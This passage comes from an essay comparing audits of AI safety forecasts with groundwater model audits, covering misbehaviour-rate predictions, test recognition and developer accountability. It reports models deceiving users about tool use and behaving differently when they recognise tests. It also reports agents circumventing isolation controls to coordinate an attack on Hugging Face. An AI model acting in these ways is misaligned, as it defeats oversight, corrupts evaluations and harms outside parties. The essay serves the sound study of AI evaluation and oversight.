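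Williams and colleagues also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. They had preregistered the hypothesis that it would do better, and they reported that the data did not support this. Of the 11 categories with large changes, their method had the smaller error in eight.

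The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

They then split the error much as a groundwater auditor would, by having GPT-5.4 answer real messages from its own users in the same simulated environment as before.

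| Comparison | Groundwater counterpart | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast and rerun with actual messages | Input error | Change in what users ask |
| Rerun with actual messages and measured rate | Model error | Differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones |

With the input error alone, the largest miss would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so wrong inputs did not fully explain the errors, as in the groundwater reruns. Williams and colleagues thought better engineering could remove much of the problem with the simulated surroundings. The evidence comes from a single release, and all 20 categories depended on the same simulation, so they resemble 20 wells in one aquifer more than 20 separate sites.

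The grading is a further weakness. A hydrogeologist can read a water level directly, but deciding whether a reply is deceptive takes judgement, and here a language model graded the replies both before and after release. If it misses a subtle deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on whether the tested model's written reasoning reveals its intentions.

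They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and their audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found none. This is encouraging, but they tested the audit's sensitivity on only one known case, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

The record covers August 2025 to March 2026 and excludes business customers, coding work and conversations with attached files. Even within that period, the rates typically varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions, which complicates this comparison, but a rate measured in the first month is clearly not a fixed property of the system.

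### Tests that a system can recognise

A language model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it, whereas an aquifer responds to a pumping test as it would to any other pumping at the same rate.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style wording.

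A model that can identify a test when asked may still not reason about being tested while it works. The model's written reasoning less often included explicit remarks about being tested. These appeared in 26.8 per cent of one set of tests for scheming (covert pursuit of unwanted goals) and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Graders were also more likely to judge that this awareness had affected the model's decisions in such tests than in simulated use.

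The effect on a measured rate could be small or enormous. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m in real use but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of the tests. Then

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

If r is 0.268, the measured rate is 73 per cent of the true rate, which is accurate enough for many purposes. If r is 0.99, it is 1 per cent, so a system that misbehaves 100 times in 100,000 appears to do so once. Running the test a million times reduces the scatter but not the bias. The developer also cannot reliably estimate r from the model's reasoning, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

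Realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are difficult when a model works on files and networks, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original session, the relevant code, past examples and read-only network services, a judge model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable successor might detect differences that it missed.

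A random sample of ordinary conversations is realistic but contains few attempts to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks. A developer's evidence is therefore least realistic for some of the most serious outcomes.

### Longer tasks and a leaking boundary

Modellers in Florida treated the result of a 75-day simulation as the worst effect a wellfield could have over many years. AI developers can make a similar mistake about task length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single ones, and then restored limited access.

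The company noted that tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour. As with groundwater models, short tests missed something important. But the company could observe the result quickly and intervene while only its own staff were using the model, whereas the Florida audit covered 12 years of pumping.

An assumption about a system's surroundings can also fail after tests gave no reason to doubt it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents, which act on their own through software tools, found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company.

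The assumption that the agents were isolated resembles the assumption of a no-flow boundary in the strip aquifer, which nobody could check from the heads measured before pumping. Testing an agent alone cannot show what it will do in contact with others. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved separately, so a limit inferred from single agents' abilities would have been too low.

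OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet. The models had reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity test, so the incident does not show how a released product would behave. One incident also cannot show how often assumptions about such controls fail, and Bredehoeft's surprise rate for groundwater models cannot replace data on AI systems.

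### Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do

Predicting what AI systems will be able to do is different from predicting how they will behave. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI systems will be able to find security flaws by a certain date and still be wrong about whether they will exploit those flaws without permission.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's review of its first predictions, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the group had expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 per cent.

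Other forecasts were too low. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, when it was actually about $20 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted a year-end score of 88 per cent on the same benchmark, when the result was 81, but underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Correcting all these forecasts for excessive optimism would have made the revenue forecasts worse. Groundwater forecasts also err in both directions.

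The figure of 65 per cent also depends on how the group combined its results. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate.

Although it was grading its own work, the AI Futures Project reported two results for its prediction about the length of coding tasks that AI systems could complete. Progress was 1.04 times the rate on a central path from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the rate on the graph it had published, which contained an error. An auditor should score the published graph, since readers relied on it, and report the corrected version separately.

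The group also used the result to revise its dates. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the original pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations use a ratio measured over less than a year, so the revised dates should have wide margins of error.

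### What a developer should put on record

A developer could make a checkable claim, for example that a named version of a model, in ordinary chat use until 31 March, will deceive users about its tools in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies. The claim should include the grading method and the range of uncertainty. If an auditor examines 30,000 randomly chosen replies and correctly finds no deception, the rare-event bound supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. But a claim of fewer than one failure per billion replies would need about three billion replies without a failure, so the developer needs other support for it, such as barriers that work even when the model misbehaves.

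The developer should store the prediction before release in a form nobody can alter. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing predictions and later checks in system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for records of what AI agents do during training. Developers could protect forecasts the same way, as the operators of the Edwards Aquifer system already do.

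De Marsily's three unities are a useful guide to the conditions a claim about an AI system should state. Unity of place would mean the same product and a similar group of users. Unity of action would mean the same tools, tasks of similar kind and length, and no new contact with other agents. Unity of time would mean the same model version and safeguards. Under these conditions, a rate measured in chat conversations would not count as evidence about coding agents.

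In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. These levels resemble Beven's limits of acceptability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, but not the model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

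The people who check a prediction should not depend on its success. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines on safety in frontier AI training, describes a review in which any of several senior managers could veto a training run. The managers might stop a bad decision, but they work for the company that wants to train the model.

For METR's outside investigation, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free model use, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR admitted that it had considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right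 of access would have less reason for that concern.

Outsiders face a more basic obstacle in checking forecasts about ordinary use, because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually cannot share them. Williams and colleagues therefore tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in about 64 per cent of cases. An outside group can thus make a rough forecast, but it still needs the company's data to check it.

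Finally, a claim should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. This comes close to an expiry date, but a scheduled review can leave an old claim in place without new evidence.

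The common rule that a groundwater forecast should reach no further ahead than its record is a reasonable starting point for deciding how far ahead a claim about an AI system should reach. A developer with three months of data on a model's use would make a claim for at most three months, and less if it planned to add new tools. The rule gives little support to claims about successors that nobody has built. In November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with reliable monitoring. Evidence from existing models would then have to apply to a different one, much as in Klemeš's proxy-basin test. OpenAI expects the limits to change as safeguards improve, so it matters that developers agree on each limit before they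 know whether the next model will meet it.

### A monitored service and an open release

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch how people use the model and change or withdraw it. OpenAI says that it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company can stop its research systems from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an incident in September. The 35-second figure does not apply to the public service, but the principle is the same as for engineers who can adjust the pumps when an excavation starts to flood. The company can replace one long prediction with a series of short ones if its monitors detect the failures that matter.

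In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, usually without the developer knowing. The copies will go on working even after a safety claim about the model expires. Similarly, the designer of a waste repository cannot stop people from drilling into it centuries later.

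| Claim | Monitored service | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| A known misbehaviour will stay below a stated rate for the next few months | Defensible if outsiders can check a sample of real use | Defensible only for unmodified copies used under the tested conditions |
| The rate will stay that low for ten years | Not defensible as a forecast, though the developer can keep checking | Not defensible |
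| Nobody will remove the safeguards | Depends on the security of the weights and of the company's systems | Not defensible |
| No modified copy will exceed a stated level of capability | Matters mainly if someone steals the weights | Needs an upper limit that covers future methods of modification |

Before an open release, a developer can retrain a copy of its model to misbehave and measure what that copy can do. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberate searches of this kind can miss behaviours, and other people will have years to find better methods. The test therefore gives a lower limit on what a modified copy could do, but the safety claim requires an upper limit.

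Open release makes one kind of post-audit easier, because researchers can keep an exact copy of the model and repeat the original tests ten years later without asking the developer for access. A company that runs its own service may have replaced the old model by then. An auditor could still compare the old prediction with whatever records the company had kept, but could not rerun the model to learn why the prediction failed unless the company had preserved the weights.
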